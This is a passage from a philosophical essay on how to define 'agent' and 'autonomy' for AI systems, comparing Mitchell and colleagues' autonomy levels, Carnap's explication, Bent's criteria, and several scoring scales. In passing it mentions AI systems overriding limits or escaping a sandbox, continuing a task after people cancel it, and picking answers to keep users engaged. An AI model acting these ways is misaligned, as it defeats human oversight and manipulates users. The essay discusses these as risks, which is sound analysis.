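
### "Fully autonomous" agents

A call to ban something depends even more on its definition. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people increase as they give up more control to a system. They doubt that AI has agency in the philosophical sense, which requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. Like Margaryan, they want people to stay in control, but they are willing to call some AI systems agents and to rank them by autonomy:

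| Level | What the system controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the program runs |
| Router | When the program uses each function | How each function works |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how | Which functions exist |
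| Fully autonomous agent | The creation and running of new code | Nothing specified |

Mitchell and colleagues object only to building fully autonomous agents, but they define these in two ways. In their introduction, they say such an agent can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". In their list of levels, they require only that the model creates and executes new code, which ordinary coding agents now do routinely. Under the shorter definition, they are calling for an end to a whole class of popular products, but under the longer one, a coding agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, is acceptable as long as it can't get out.

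The meaning of "fully autonomous agent" also affects whether Mitchell and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusions. They find no clear benefit from such agents. This is hard to believe if the term covers every coding agent, because AI has already completed large programming jobs. The finding is more plausible if the term covers only systems that can override every limit people set, since most of the benefits seem available without that ability.

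Some of the risks they describe don't depend on writing code. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could empty it, but a multi-step agent could do that with an ordinary payment function supplied by its developers. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument for having people check a computer's output before anyone acts on it, but those computers weren't writing code, so it isn't an argument against letting programs do so.

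Mitchell and colleagues are right that vague talk of "agents" causes confusion, and their levels are much clearer than most of the definitions Willison collected. But their paper supports at least two different rules. One would forbid an AI system from running code it wrote itself unless the code stays within limits people have set. The other would require a person's approval before any action that could do serious harm. A hospital could follow the second rule without the first by letting a program write and run whatever code it needed to analyse test results, while requiring a doctor to approve every change in treatment.

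## How could the vocabulary be improved?

Mitchell and colleagues' paper supports two different rules partly because it defines "fully autonomous agent" in two ways. They could fix this by picking one definition, but they would need a reason for their choice. Philosophers who work on conceptual engineering have suggested several standards for judging whether a new definition is better than an old one.

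### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called his version of the method explication. It replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that does the same job better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted four things from the replacement, all of them matters of degree:

- **Exactness.** It should have clear rules of use, if possible within a precise language such as mathematics.
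- **Similarity.** People should be able to use it in place of the old concept for the purpose at hand.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should help people to state general laws or to make connections with theories that already work.
- **Simplicity.** It should be no more complicated than the other three aims require.

These aims can conflict. The word "fish" used to cover whales. When biologists excluded whales, they gave up some similarity to everyday usage but gained a concept that was more useful in their research.

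Carnap's work on evidence shows how splitting a concept in two can remove a paradox. Suppose someone tosses a coin and rolls a die, and we learn that the coin landed heads. This doubles the probability of "the coin landed heads and the die shows six", from 1/12 to 1/6, so it seems to confirm that claim. Since the claim implies that the die shows six, the coin's result seems to confirm that too. By similar reasoning, almost anything would confirm anything else.

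The mistake is to switch between two meanings of "confirm". Evidence incrementally confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and absolutely confirms it if it makes the probability higher than some threshold, such as 0.9. The coin incrementally confirms the combined claim, but only absolute confirmation carries over to everything a claim implies. The probability of a six stayed at 1/6. People make the same kind of mistake when they argue from utility-1 to utility-2.

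Carnap thought that an explication can only be more or less useful and that one word can have several, so he didn't treat either of the two concepts as the correct account of confirmation. The numbered senses of "agent" are rough explications of this kind. Agent-2 is useful for deciding where to put a human check, and agent-3 for predicting whether a system will look for ways around an obstacle.

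Carnap also noticed that scientific concepts often develop from categories ("warm") to comparisons ("warmer than") to numbers ("25 degrees"). The formal measures of goal-directedness are attempts at the last step. But Carnap allowed that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical version, in which case a good comparison is more useful than forcing the concept onto a numerical scale.

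### What do we want the word for?

Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes and contrasts it with re-engineering them for other purposes. The philosopher Sally Haslanger is best known for the second kind, which she calls ameliorative inquiry. She asks what we want a concept to do, including practically and politically, and then revises the concept to do it.

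Haslanger also distinguishes the concept people think they are applying (the manifest concept) from the one that guides their decisions (the operative concept). Suppose a hospital's staff believe they check the decisions of every "autonomous" system, but in practice they check only the products of AI companies and never the old pump that adjusts a patient's drip by itself. The pump then falls under their manifest concept of autonomy but not their operative one.

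In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply these ideas to the term "AI safety". They think many researchers would agree that AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. But in practice, some people reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves out most work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out philosophical work on whether AIs would seek power.

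They want a concept of AI safety to explain what the field's typical research projects have in common and to help reduce harm. They argue that the broad definition does both best. For instance, language models can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the training text, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different fields.

For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, each using one of the definitions to choose its projects and experts. They expect the community with the broad definition to prevent the most harm, because it ranks projects only by how much harm it thinks each will prevent.

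This argument assumes much of what it is meant to show. A community that ranked projects perfectly by harm prevented would do well, but a broad definition doesn't guarantee good rankings. A narrower field could do more good if other fields cover the rest, just as a hospital can have a heart clinic without neglecting broken legs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that work on catastrophic harm will turn out to have no more merit than other work. Someone who expects an AI takeover will disagree, and that disagreement is about AI rather than the meaning of "AI safety".

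Their method is still useful for "agent", because it makes people say what they need the word for before they argue about its definition. Most people in these debates want to use the word to predict what a system will do or to decide which precautions it needs. Proposals for improving the vocabulary fall into three groups.

### Keep the word and define it strictly

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) illustrates the confusion with two papers from a single AI conference. One used "agents" for language models that make medical decisions together, while the other used it for programs that learned to play hide and seek. Researchers have also built competing benchmarks for "agents" that measure different things. Bent quotes the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who warned as early as 1995 that "agent" might become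 a "noise term".

Bent proposes that a system should count as an agent only if it meets three requirements:

1. It changes its environment in a lasting and measurable way.
2. It pursues goals through plans with several steps, and adapts those goals to its circumstances.
3. It keeps track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

Systems that meet the requirements can be more or less agent-like on five dimensions: how they interact with their environment, how complex their goals are, how consistent they are over time, how well they learn, and how well they cope without help. A robot vacuum cleaner meets the requirements, but simple chatbots and image classifiers don't. A language model with tools may or may not meet them, depending on how engineers have connected it.

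A strict definition gives a yes-or-no answer, which lawmakers and benchmark designers often need, and it lets people keep a familiar word. But Bent's definition classifies some systems oddly. Its second requirement excludes systems with "fixed optimization targets", so a program that maximized one fixed quantity would not be an agent, although this is the kind of agent that has worried AI safety researchers most. Yet the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent even though it has a single cleaning objective. Bent also excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly because they can't learn, but learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner can't learn either.

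Better drafting could remove the inconsistencies. The problem with the ruthless maximizer is more serious, because it comes from trying to summarize how researchers have used the word. A regulator who wanted the word to pick out dangerous systems would have started with the maximizer.

### Replace the yes-or-no question with scales

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination, but does not say which systems are agents. The characteristics are working out for itself how to achieve a goal, affecting the world without a person in between, acting as if designed to achieve a measurable objective, and planning over the long term. For example, someone who uses a search engine to write a literature review has to choose the queries, read the papers and compile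 the results, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic.

They keep the word "agency" to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. But they insist that developers are still responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who causes harm. Harari and Margaryan could both accept this position, since it includes his warning about control and her point about responsibility.

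The long-term planning scale, one of the four, needs to be split. Chan and colleagues define it to cover both making a series of connected decisions and making predictions about the distant future. A program that forecasts rainfall in 2080 would therefore score higher than one that only forecasts tomorrow's, although neither plans anything.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four different scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. Goal complexity and generality concern how complicated a system's goals can be and how many kinds of task it can do. They rated four systems, all of which are now old:

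| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Arguing about whether Claude or the car is more of an agent would be pointless, because the car scores higher on two scales and Claude on another. The profiles can also help people choose precautions. The car needs road safety tests because it has physical effects, while Claude's generality means problems could appear in many industries at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile can change when someone gives the same model new tools or memory.

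The numbers look more exact than they are. Efficacy combines how much a system can change (from 1 for a little to 3 for nearly everything) with where it operates (1 for a simulation, 2 for a setting where it acts through people, and 3 for the physical world). The values in their table follow a simple rule:

efficacy = amount of change + setting − 1

An AI with nearly complete influence over what people do scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and so does a machine with moderate influence over physical objects (2 + 3 − 1 = 4). It's hard to believe that the two are equally dangerous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the table only as initial guidance and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

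Their profiles also leave out the property that matters most for agent-3. A chatbot that picks whichever answers will keep users talking could have the same profile as one that gives equally good advice without considering whether users will keep talking. This is because the goal-complexity scale measures how complicated a goal a system can handle, not which of its outputs serve a goal.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* defines functional agency in a way that comes closer to agent-3. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each requirement has levels. For the second, a system may represent only which things tend to occur together, or what would happen if it acted, or what would have happened if it had acted differently. In 2025 the paper placed language models on the lowest of these three levels,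 below self-driving cars. That placement looks doubtful for models that now write code, run it and use the results to decide what to change.

Scales preserve information that a yes-or-no definition loses, but they have two drawbacks. A legislator still has to choose the score at which a rule begins to apply. There are also now many competing sets of scales, including one with eight dimensions in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025). Even shared labels can mean different things, so people could easily end up arguing about "autonomy" instead of "agent". Bent uses "autonomy" largely to mean recovering from errors without help, whereas Chan and colleagues connect it mainly with affecting the world directly and say that many factory robots have autonomy but not agency.

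### Drop the word

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) think researchers should rely much less on the idea of an agent. A language model works by multiplying large arrays of numbers, and in their view, saying it has "beliefs" or "plans" adds nothing to the mathematics. They worry that such talk encourages engineers to imitate human minds when other designs might work better. They would rather study how whole systems behave and how systems model the world.

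Changing the unit of analysis from a single program to the whole system helps when no one part is responsible for a result. Suppose two petrol stations use programs that match each other's price rises but not each other's cuts. Neither program has the goal of making petrol expensive across the town, but together they have that effect. Asking which program is the agent wouldn't help anyone bring prices down. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* similarly suggests modelling goal-directedness as something that emerges from systems of many agents, although this still requires a way to identify the agents.

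Dropping agent language would mainly make it harder to predict what a system will do. Like Dennett's Martians, an engineer who looked only at the billions of numbers inside a coding system would miss a useful pattern. The engineer could predict far more of the system's behavior by assuming that it is trying to pass the tests. Gardner and Baulin accept that agent language is a useful rule of thumb. They also warn that giving up established designs too early could have unforeseen effects, and that systems without defined roles might be harder to explain and control.

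Their replacement terms may not help much. They use "agentic" for AI that gives the impression of agency and "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far means only living things. The two words look almost the same, and they admit that "agential systems" is ambiguous too.

### Where should a definition start?

AI safety researchers have also debated online how to define goal-directedness. One approach takes the arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous, finds the property they rely on, and calls that property goal-directedness. The objection is that this can be circular. Omohundro's arguments that AIs would try to improve themselves, for example, rely on the idea that a goal-directed system does whatever helps it reach its goals, which is the idea that needed defining. So some researchers preferred to start with intuitions about what having a goal involves,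 turn these into a definition, and only then check whether the arguments about danger still hold.

Others answered that the two approaches are hard to keep apart, because intuitions about people may miss important possibilities and intuitions about superintelligent machines already come from thinking about the danger. They also doubted that goal-directedness has a fundamental definition, any more than "table" or "democracy" does. They suggested treating it as a cluster of traits and looking for those that make a system much more dangerous but not much more capable, so that developers could train systems without them. One such trait might be continuing with a task after people have cancelled it.

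The two sides ended up largely agreeing. Those who wanted to start from intuitions accepted that a definition could ignore some of them if it was useful for the arguments about risk. In Carnap's terms, they would accept less similarity for more fruitfulness.

A related complaint is that "agent" is a "dirty concept", one that brings in hidden assumptions. Critics have said the same of "working memory" in cognitive science, where a paper may introduce the term in a broad sense that involves deliberate control and then measure something much narrower. Similarly, an AI paper could open with a warning about scheming agents and then test only whether a program can use a search engine. The proposed remedy is to catalogue the definitions researchers use and say each time which one applies. This is less ambitious than Bent's proposal, but it doesn't require anyone to give up a definition that works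 for them.

In 2026 there was a similar argument over whether agency is a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is and not just what interests us. The sceptical view was that "agency" is a convenient summary of other facts, such as how a system models itself and processes information. Treating it as a natural kind encourages people to see every real agent as an imperfect version of an ideal one that maximizes expected utility, and to assume that AIs will develop towards this ideal.

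Some critics replied that a category is natural enough if it is useful to science, and that agency clearly is. This part of the disagreement was verbal, because the sceptics already granted that agency was useful and denied only that it had a clear boundary or could be reduced to one clear property. Other critics made the more substantive point that doubts about ideal utility maximizers are no reason to ignore goal-directed systems in general, especially when companies can make money by building them.

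The sceptical side also suggested that describing AIs as relentless maximizers might help to make them that way, because language models learn from what people write about AI. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on texts that differ only in how they describe AIs, then comparing how the copies respond when someone cancels a task.

### Describing systems without the word

The criticisms of the existing scales suggest a description with five parts: what a system can do, what needs a person's approval, which outputs the system selects for their effects, how far ahead it plans, and how many kinds of task it can handle. The first and third correspond to two of LawZero's three pillars of agency. Here is how typical versions of four systems might look, with the coding agent renamed to avoid the word:

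| System | What can it do? | What needs approval? | What does it select for its effects? | How far ahead does it plan? | How general is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Display routes | Following a route | Routes, for short journey times, but not the way it displays them | One journey | One kind of task |
| Chatbot without tools | Display text | Acting on its advice | Possibly its answers, for the user's approval | Usually one conversation | Many kinds of task |
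| Coding assistant | Edit files and run programs in a sandbox | Releasing the finished code | Edits and commands, for passing tests | Hours or days | Many kinds of programming |
| Guarded predictor | Give a probability or withhold it | Acting on the probability | The guardrail withholds answers to prevent harm, but the predictor is not supposed to select answers this way | Not at all, though it can make forecasts about the distant future | Questions on many subjects |

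Genewein and colleagues call a question-answering machine an agent, and Bengio and colleagues deny that their predictor is one, but both groups could accept the predictor's entries in the second and third columns of the table. Any remaining disagreement would be about the fourth. The table would also have helped Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. It lists a driver's approval separately from the planner's selection of routes, which makes it hard to conclude from the driver's approval that the planner has no reason to mislead the driver.

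A survey could ask firms whether their AI can send payments, and whether a person approves each one, instead of asking whether they use "agents". Similarly, Aguirre and Karnofsky can say that a self-driving car drives without approval, chooses its movements for their effects and does only one kind of job. They can then discuss whether the law should allow that combination, even if they disagree about whether the car is a tool.

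The description has to specify the version of the system. If a developer gives the chatbot a tool for making payments, the second column changes, and the third changes too if nobody has to confirm each payment. The fourth may not change. Two people who disagree about "the chatbot" may just have different versions in mind.

People could argue about the word "select" too, as Rosa and Tom did. They can then replace it with a test, such as whether the system would change its answer if it learned that the answer would have different effects. The chatbot's row has "possibly" because nobody has established the fact in question. A researcher could investigate it by asking the chatbot questions to which the most popular answer is false.

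### Changing the subject

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept, as Carnap recommended, changes the subject instead of solving the original philosophical problem. Someone who wanted to know whether chatbots are agents might object to the table for the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many such problems result from the vagueness of ordinary language. If a problem disappears when people speak more precisely, it was only a problem with the wording.

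That reply works for some questions and not for others. A hospital can use the table to decide which steps a doctor should approve. The table doesn't help settle whether an AI could ever deserve blame for a patient's death, because none of its columns concerns blame. So before replacing a word, it makes sense to list the questions people use it to ask and check that the replacement works for them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept a similar limit. They allow their definition of AI safety to give some surprising results, but they think a definition too far from ordinary usage would change the subject.

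### Who controls what words mean?

In *Fixing Language* (2018), the philosopher Herman Cappelen doubts that anyone can deliberately change what words mean, though he thinks people should keep trying. On his view, a word's meaning depends on things such as its history and how experts use it, and people know little about most of these and control hardly any.

Organizations sometimes succeed in changing how a word is used. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and textbooks soon followed. But astronomers had one recognized body that could hold a vote, and few people had a financial interest in calling Pluto a planet. AI research has no such body, and companies have a financial reason to call as many products as possible "agents".

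Bent replies that nobody has to enforce the new definition, since researchers can adopt it when they find it useful. This seems too hopeful about the word "agent" as a whole, because Wooldridge and Jennings gave their warning more than 30 years ago and Willison still collected 211 definitions.

Changing usage locally is much easier. A contract, statute or benchmark can define its own terms or avoid the disputed word, whatever everyone else does. In the insurance case, the policy excluded losses caused by "autonomous agents", and the clerk approved payments in batches without reading them. If the policy had instead excluded "payments that no employee individually reviewed", the firm and the insurer would have known that it didn't cover the $90,000.

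### Losing a useful idea

People who give up "agent" may also lose a useful generalization. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways. If all 32 were equally common, knowing whether a system was an "agent" would on average give us at most a fifth of the information needed to identify its combination. But if the features nearly always occurred together, it would give us almost all of that information. Similarly, doctors find it useful to name a syndrome when symptoms tend to occur together, even before they know the cause.

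How useful the word "agent" is depends partly on facts about AI. If Yudkowsky is right that the abilities needed for hard tasks tend to come together, "agent" will be a good summary of very capable systems. If Ngo is right that developers can separate those abilities, the word will often be misleading.

A single word could also be useful for a dangerous combination. Suppose a serious accident requires an AI to have the means to cause it, to act without a check, and to select a harmful action. Suppose also that these three conditions are independent, with the following probabilities:

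| System | Has the means | Nobody checks | Selects a harmful action | Average | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

System A has the higher average, but only system B can cause the accident. Anyone who adds up scores on separate scales could wrongly conclude that A is more dangerous, so Chan and colleagues are right to emphasize combinations. Regulators could avoid this mistake by reserving a word for systems that meet all three conditions to some degree. That word could be "agent", as long as they print the conditions next to it.
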